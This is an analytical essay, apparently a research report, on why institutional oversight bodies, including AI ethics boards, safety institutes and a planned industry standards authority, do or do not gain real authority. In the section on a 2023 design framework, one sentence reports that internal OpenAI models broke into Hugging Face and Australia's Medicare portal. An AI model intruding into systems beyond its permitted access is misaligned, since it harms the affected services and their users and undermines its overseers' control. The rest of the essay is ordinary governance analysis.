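In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered one explanation, that organisations often adopt a structure because other people regard it as proper, whether or not it helps with the work. If the structure gets in the way, the organisation keeps it for show and carries on much as before. This is called decoupling, and it can happen even when the people who set up an ethics board sincerely believe in it.

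If decoupling is the problem, new bodies should appear when outsiders are watching and should resemble bodies elsewhere. They should have impressive members but little influence on important decisions, and their founders should avoid measuring whether they work. Research on regulators gives some support to the prediction about imitation. Gilardi found that governments were more likely to create an independent regulator when more already existed elsewhere, even after he controlled for other reasons. But governments also copy things that work, so imitation alone is weak evidence of decoupling.

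The political scientist Terry Moe proposed a different explanation in 1989. An American law usually needs votes from some people who dislike it. Opponents who cannot prevent a new agency can still demand procedures and limits that make it ineffective. Its supporters may add restrictions too, because they fear that opponents will one day run it. Moe's theory predicts that an agency's weaknesses will appear in its founding text, result from bargaining, and be worst where the agency threatens a powerful interest.

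This theory explains little about Google's external council, because Google designed it alone. It is more useful for understanding laws that many parties negotiate, such as the EU's AI Act.

One explanation is ordinary delay. Governments have to approve budgets, vet candidates and hire staff, and an election can interrupt all of this. If this is the cause, popular and harmless bodies should be delayed about as much as threatening ones, and the delays should end. The National AI Advisory Committee, for example, posed little threat to anyone, but it took more than a year to get its first members.

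The three explanations are very hard to tell apart in a body's first year. The best evidence comes later, when the body has members and money. If the problem was ordinary delay, the body should then begin useful work. If opponents weakened the body, its own rules will limit what it can do. If the problem was decoupling, the body may hold regular meetings and produce reports while the organisation makes its important decisions elsewhere. More than one explanation can apply to the same body, since a founder who has lost interest may be happy to let an ordinary delay continue.

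### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) shows how long a body can exist in law without being able to act. Congress created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to check that counter-terrorism programmes respected people's rights. In 2007 Congress made it an independent agency with five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms.

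The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012. The Senate then confirmed four, and in May 2013 it confirmed a chair, who had the power to hire staff. In January 2014 the board published a report concluding that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked an adequate legal basis. A board that could reasonably have been called a sham in 2011 was challenging one of the government's most sensitive programmes three years later.

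The board had no members for more than four years, which is too long to blame on ordinary delay alone. Moe's theory helps a little to explain the vacancy, because the law required both the president and the Senate to act before anyone could take a seat. Either could leave the board empty without having to defend closing it.

The PCLOB also cannot act unless at least three members are present, so three empty seats are enough to stop it. It lacked this quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, and lost it again in January 2025, when the Trump administration fired three Democratic members.

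Two of the three dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled their dismissals "null and void" (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The government appealed, and LeBlanc and Felten argued that Congress had given members fixed terms and removed wording that let them serve at the president's "pleasure" (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). Eleven members of Congress supported them (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence*, 2025).

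Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025) explain in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that the appeals court put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar one about the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired a member of that commission without cause. The decision overturned a 91-year-old precedent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

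That ruling doesn't necessarily decide the PCLOB's case. It covers agencies with several members that "exercise executive power", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. The PCLOB investigates and advises but does not enforce rules against anyone, so its members can argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them. In mid-November 2026, Hannah James was still urging the court to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). If the court accepts the distinction, American law will give people who advise the government more job protection than it gives people who enforce rules.

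Leaving seats empty is a convenient way to disable a body because it needs no vote in Congress and attracts less attention than abolition. Removing members is more visible but just as effective. In July 2026, Trump removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan federal body (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Its staff could continue daily work, but the lack of leaders could affect decisions about voting technology and standards (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*).

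A full set of members doesn't guarantee authority either, so counting filled seats can mislead. In October 2026, a State Department appeals board gained new members soon after the administration had limited the board's authority to challenge employee dismissals (Heckman, 2026, *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*).

### How far this applies to advisory boards and companies

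The survival figures do not apply directly to AI advisory boards, because Lewis excluded agencies whose only function was to advise. Advisory boards probably close more often and sooner, because they have few staff to dismiss or functions to transfer. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians need less evidence of failure before closing an agency that is easier to close. Google's council lasted nine days and the Homeland Security AI board about nine months, so the peak at five years is a poor guide to such boards.

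Being established by statute should help American government boards as well as agencies, because a president needs Congress to repeal a law in either case. The benefit may be smaller in countries like Britain, where a government with a majority in Parliament can usually change the law if it is willing to spend the time. Even there, repealing a law requires a public debate, which closing a non-statutory board does not.

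These findings apply less directly to companies, which have no elections. The closest equivalent to a new governing party is a new chief executive or a change of strategy. A company that oversees itself also has no legislature to stop it from closing its oversight board. A charter or trust can partly substitute for a statute, but none of these studies tested whether either makes a board last longer.

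The findings on independence in practice probably apply beyond public regulators. A company's ethics board also depends on who appoints its members, who pays for its work and what information it receives. But Maggetti studied only regulators with legal powers.

Survival also overstates success, because Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal closures as failures to survive. They acknowledged that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead", but thought this was rare and often led to formal closure. It may be much more common among small advisory bodies, where losing a few people can stop all the work. The PCLOB would count as surviving both its years without members and the dismissals of 2025.

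## Which design features separate the bodies that exercised authority

Research on agency survival does not show what gives an oversight body authority, because an agency can last for decades without changing anything. The nine AI cases are a much smaller sample, but they include evidence of what each body did to the party it oversaw.

### The nine cases against the six tests

Several cases involved more than one body, and the table covers one from each. The American row is about CAISI, the federal testing centre. The OpenAI row describes the nonprofit board as it was in November 2023, because that board openly defied management.

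| Body | 1. Founding instrument | 2. People | 3. Money | 4. Access to information | 5. Published findings or decisions | 6. Effect on an unwilling party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Blog post | Eight members, one of whom soon left | None announced | Never tested | None | None |
| Axon's first ethics board | Published terms | Outside members, university staff | Payments from Axon | Good until 2022 | Yes | Some, partly through publicity |
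| UK data ethics centre | Terms of reference | Board and staff | Department's budget | Whatever partners agreed to share | Yes | Little sign of any |
| Australia's AI Advisory Body | Announcement only | 12 nominees, no members | Share of a A$21.6 million package | None | None | None |
| US CAISI | Department's decision | Staff, but unstable leadership | Up to $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements | Yes, until the 2026 halt | None known |
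| EU AI Office | Act of the EU legislature | More than 140 staff | Public budget | Legal right since August 2026 | Guidance, but no announced model evaluation | Companies had to answer questions |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Company's governing documents | Six directors | No separate budget known | Weak in practice | Dismissal announced without details | Chief executive out for five days |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | Over 100 technical experts | About $80 million a year | Voluntary, with a gap in 2026 | Yes, often aggregated | Fixes, mostly by willing companies |
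| Meta's Oversight Board | Charter and bylaws | Members and staff | Trust, with shrinking payments | Partial, as Meta can refuse | Yes | Meta restores or removes posts |

Meta's board has the clearest record on the sixth test, though only on individual posts. The EU's AI Office has forced companies to answer questions, Axon's board probably stopped or delayed some products, and a decision by OpenAI's board stood for less than a week. The British institute has changed more AI products than any of these bodies, but mainly with the companies' consent.

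A design feature is necessary if no body exercised authority without it, and sufficient if every body that had it exercised authority. One clear counterexample rules out either claim, but finding none among nine cases is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

### Legal basis

The EU's AI Office is the best argument for giving oversight bodies their powers by statute. Under the AI Act, it could formally demand better documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Act's opponents could change the law only in public.

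Meta's Oversight Board has no statute, but it regularly reverses Meta's decisions under a charter that Meta wrote. A body can therefore have authority without a statute, at least on small questions. A statute is also not enough by itself, since the US privacy oversight board had no members for more than four years despite having one. A legal basis seems to help, mostly because it makes a body harder to close. How much authority it gives depends on what the law requires the overseen party to do.

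### Who appoints and removes the members

Meta's trustees cannot remove a board member over a content decision. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same protection, and would also require a special majority for any removal. The White House, by contrast, had CAISI's director removed after four days, and officials later restricted what the centre could publish.

Axon appointed the first members of its board itself, yet the board voted 8–4 against the company's Taser drone. Axon had deliberately looked for people who were sceptical of the police, and this seems to have mattered more than who appointed them. At OpenAI, protection from removal was not enough. Its investors had no vote on the directors in 2023, but three of the four who dismissed Sam Altman still gave up their seats when he returned. Such protection does help, probably more for a body led by one person than for a board whose members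 can resign together.

### Protected money

Every body that did sustained work had some money, so a budget is probably necessary. It is less clear how much protecting the budget from the founder helps.

Meta cannot take back its payments to the Oversight Board's trust, so an unpopular ruling does not put this year's salaries at risk. But Meta has already cut its later payments, so the trust gave the board several years of security rather than permanent independence.

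Axon's members had no such protection, because the company paid them directly. But a member who attended both annual meetings received about $15,000 a year, which was probably too little to influence professors and lawyers with other jobs. The risk is greater for a body whose staff depend on it for a living. Protected money helps, but the founder can still control a body in other ways. CAISI's budget stayed the same while it lost the freedom to publish.

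### Information and the New York task force

A body with a legal mandate can still lack basic facts about what it oversees. New York City created its Automated Decision Systems Task Force under Local Law 49 of 2018 to recommend how the city should manage the software its agencies used to make or help make decisions. Its members came from the city government and outside organisations.

The mayor's office had rejected any mandatory reporting in the law, arguing that it would reveal proprietary information, according to InfoQ (2018). The article also warned that the task force could not make good recommendations unless agencies and their contractors cooperated.

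City agencies did not cooperate much. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a New York privacy group, members confirmed at a public forum on 30 April 2019 that the city still had not given them a list of the systems it operated. Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reported that agencies were used to keeping their suppliers' technology secret. It also quoted an account that delays had become "outright denials" by that spring.

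The members also struggled to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. Meredith Whittaker, a member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, disputed the suggestion that a broad definition was holding up the work. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, she argued that even a spreadsheet could count, depending on what an agency used it for. Nobody could easily list every spreadsheet that influences a decision, but agencies could have started with the obvious systems, and the members could have tested each definition on real examples.

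The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its report that November and described its recommendations as advisory. The city created the post of algorithms officer. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute told Nextgov that the post was an effort by the mayor and the city "to seem like they did something". She had edited the institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a shadow report with recommendations for particular agencies and advice for any government planning a similar task force.

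The task force had a law, members and a published report, so it would pass three of the six tests. But without a list of the city's systems, it could not examine how they worked, and an agency that disliked its advice could reply that the members did not know which systems the agency used.

An oversight body can have good information and still lack authority. Members of Axon's oversight body said the company had never refused them information, yet it announced its drone against their advice. OpenAI's directors briefly exercised authority without good information, but their decision was harder to defend because they could not produce convincing evidence.

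The British institute has had plenty of access without a legal right to it. Access therefore looks close to necessary for lasting authority, while a legal right helps protect against losing it. That protection would have been useful in September 2026, when the institute lost access to new American models for more than two weeks.

### Binding decisions and duties to reply

Of all the features, a company's promise to obey looks the closest to sufficient to give a body authority. Meta agreed in advance to carry out its board's rulings and, by the board's account, has done so. But the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman was also binding, and it lasted only five days. This is probably because Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post, whereas OpenAI stood to lose most of its staff if the dismissal held.

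An oversight body can exercise authority without binding power. Meta's Oversight Board had more effect with its non-binding advice on the word "shaheed" than with most of its binding orders. Founders also tend to exclude their most important decisions from a body's binding power. OpenAI's current safety committee is an exception because it can halt a model's release, but it is not publicly known to have done so.

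Schuett and colleagues describe a compromise that might make companies less reluctant. A contract could let a company's directors override the ethics board, but only by the same majority the ethics board had reached. If Axon had accepted such a rule, the ethics board's 8–4 vote would have stood unless two-thirds of Axon's directors voted to overrule it. The company would have kept the final say, but its directors would have had to take responsibility for overruling the ethics board.

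A weaker option is to require the founder to reply to the body's recommendations. Meta generally answers its board's recommendations, whereas the British government missed its own deadline for answering a major review by the data ethics centre. Neither faced a legal penalty for failing to reply, but Meta's board publicly tracks what Meta has done with each recommendation. A duty to reply therefore seems to help when someone tracks the founder's responses publicly, although the founder can still reject the recommendations.

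### Publication without the founder's consent

Axon's board got its most visible result by going public, when nine members resigned and Axon paused the drone. The members could explain their reasons only because Axon had already announced the product. A body that needs permission to publish can lose the ability to speak publicly just when it matters, as CAISI did in 2026.

Other bodies published freely with little effect. The British data ethics centre published large reviews and its board's minutes, but ministers still dropped its promised statute. Private reporting can also work. The British AI Security Institute reports the flaws it finds to companies, which often fix them before the public hears of them.

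Freedom to publish is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exercising authority. It is most useful to a body with no other power, if somebody outside will act on what it publishes. It also affects how much people trust the body. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, campaigners complained that New York's task force, which did not post its agendas or minutes, had begun to resemble the opaque algorithms it was studying.

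### Backing from someone who can impose a cost

OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but Microsoft and the staff could make the dismissal ruinous. At Axon, the resigning members had public anger on their side, and the company had customers and a reputation to protect. The EU's AI Office can back its questions with the power to recommend fines. In each of these disputes, the side that could do the other more harm got more of what it wanted.

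A government that can block model releases may not need an oversight body. By August 2026, the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. This is real control over unwilling companies. But if outsiders don't know the criteria, they can't tell whether the government is blocking the dangerous models.

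Meta's board is evidence that backing is not necessary, because no outside body enforces its rulings. Breaking its promise to follow them would embarrass Meta, but would do little harm to such a large company. The British institute shows that backing is not sufficient either. It had the prime minister's support in September 2026, but the White House could do more harm to OpenAI and Anthropic than he could.

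Backing therefore looks close to necessary when obedience requires a large sacrifice, and merely helpful when it requires little. This conclusion needs some caution because the stronger side is easy to identify after a dispute, so a fairer test is whether someone could have identified it beforehand. At OpenAI that was possible, since it was well known in October 2023 that Microsoft supplied the computing power and that the researchers could leave.

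### A design framework from 2023

Most of these features also appear in Schuett and colleagues' paper, which divides the design of a company's ethics board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

A board could advise the directors, oversee the release of models and research, help assess particular risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethics principles, or give whistleblowers someone to contact. Schuett and colleagues consider release decisions one of the most important points for intervention. The incidents of 2026 suggest that a board should be involved earlier, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal were still internal.

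An external board is likely to be more independent but slower to learn how the company works. Axon's board was an exception because its outside members had very good information. A board can combine some independence with knowledge of the company by having members attend meetings inside it, as the chair of OpenAI's safety committee now does.

Their advice on membership fits the cases well. They suggest that a special committee should often choose the first members, because a bad start can threaten the whole board, as it did at Google. None of the external boards they knew of seemed to require full-time work. A part-time member can judge a policy or a single post, but would struggle to keep up with a laboratory that constantly trains new models.

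Some decision-making rules can disable a board. If the quorum is too high, or only the company can call a meeting, the board cannot respond to an emergency. The American privacy board has twice lost its quorum because of empty seats. Even when a board can meet quickly, the company may ignore it. Axon's chair called an emergency meeting about the drone, and the company went ahead anyway.

Schuett and colleagues prefer to fund a board indirectly, such as by paying several years' money into a trust in advance. They also advise a board to gather some of its own information, for example by getting to know a few trusted employees, instead of relying on what management provides.

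The cases differ from the paper most clearly on the role of employees. Schuett and colleagues list a threat by staff to leave among the pressures that can make a company follow its board, but in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used that threat against the board. Employees can give a board power only if they agree with it, and they may well side with a popular chief executive whose success has made their shares valuable.

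In the paper, Schuett and colleagues reason about options from examples and do not measure outcomes, so they can explain why a trust might protect a board, but not how much longer boards with trusts survive. They doubt that any one design suits every company, and they regard an ethics board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other checks.

### Limits of the comparison

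Nine bodies are very few for judging seven features. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and nine bodies could cover at most nine.

The features also tend to occur together. Meta's board has a charter, a trust, protected members, binding rulings and the freedom to publish. Any one of these, or the combination, could explain its record.

A more serious problem is that the founding company's attitude may explain both the design and the result. A company that sincerely wants a check on itself will probably design a strong board and then listen to it, while a reluctant one could copy Meta's charter word for word and find ways round it. The best evidence would come from a company whose attitude changed after it had fixed the design. Meta comes close, because in January 2025 it moved away from much of the moderation policy its board had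 supported, yet it has continued to carry out the board's rulings. The charter therefore seems to have some effect apart from the company's attitude, at least where the rulings are easy to follow.

Press coverage distorts the comparison. It rarely reports quiet successes, so the public record understates them, and it gives little attention to some failures, such as the end of Australia's advisory body.

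In the table above, only Google's council and Australia's advisory body never started work. These cases show that announced bodies sometimes never become operational, but not how often. To calculate a failure rate, a researcher would need to list AI oversight bodies as they were announced and check each one some years later. A list of the bodies that exist today would miss the short-lived ones, as Kaufman's study of American agencies did. Schuett and colleagues compare the sizes of five boards, two of which had already collapsed, but they chose the boards as illustrations, so their comparison doesn't give a failure rate either.

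### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new oversight body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so these features can be applied to it before the outcome is known. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

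In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. American brokerage firms fund FINRA to oversee them, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under his proposal, AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, including hacking and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them "to be deployed in the US market", as SiliconANGLE quoted him.

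The heads of the other two companies differed on who should hold the power. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would use access to models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

The original plan gave the new standards body a source of legal authority. The SEC would oversee it, and the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations (Fortune, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration, and that the companies went ahead without government oversight. The body would set standards for testing models before release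 and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports do not describe any enforcement powers.

The plan therefore copies FINRA without the SEC, which is the part that could impose a cost on a company that refused to cooperate.

The companies still have a reasonable argument for acting together. A laboratory that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all would prefer to be careful. Altman said it was good for the industry to coordinate and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Even a voluntary common standard could ease the pressure to hurry, provided each company believed that the others were following it.

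Critics raised two objections to the plan that are hard to satisfy together. Senator Bernie Sanders did not trust technology leaders to keep their pledges and wanted binding international rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the dominant laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A body run by three companies would have real authority if it could keep a model off the market, but it could also use that power against competitors. Removing the power would reduce the threat to Cohere, but the body would then do less to restrain its founders.

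*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, offers detailed advice on designing such a body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), two of whom had been senior AI officials in the US government, wrote it in July, when they expected the SEC to supervise the body. They thought a body of this kind could be reasonable if it reported to the SEC, so their support does not automatically extend to the September plan.

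The main worry about funding is that companies would be paying for their own evaluation, much as bond issuers pay the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public than industry members on its board, but critics fear that the public members' own interests can shift over time.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, companies pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions carry out the evaluations. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because skilled staff and large-scale testing are expensive. Splitting the work partly answers him, since writing standards is probably much cheaper than testing models, but the evaluators would still need funding.

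They recommend a single agreement that commits each company to several years of both funding and access, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. The access should include unreleased internal models. This would address the British institute's dependence on goodwill and the failure of most release checks to cover such models. The reported plan covers incident reporting, which might reveal some internal problems, but its testing standards apply before release.

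Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a company's processes and continuing monitoring, because a test of one model soon goes out of date. Some findings would be too dangerous to publish, so they suggest deciding from the start which results should be public, confidential to the laboratory or classified. CAISI had no such protection when officials told it to stop publishing, which supports this advice. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups.

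The federal government might still back the planned body. All three founders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump in September. It focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The planned body could certify the auditors, and the White House could press a company that failed an audit, but the commitment is voluntary. Writing for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation, but warned that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

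The Standards Authority would probably pass the first three tests quickly, because its founders are rich and were already considering candidates for chief executive. It would also have an advantage over Google's council, since no single company could easily close it. The harder test would come when one of its three founders wanted to release a model that failed the body's standards. The body would only be advising its founders if that company could release the model anyway and keep its place in the organisation.
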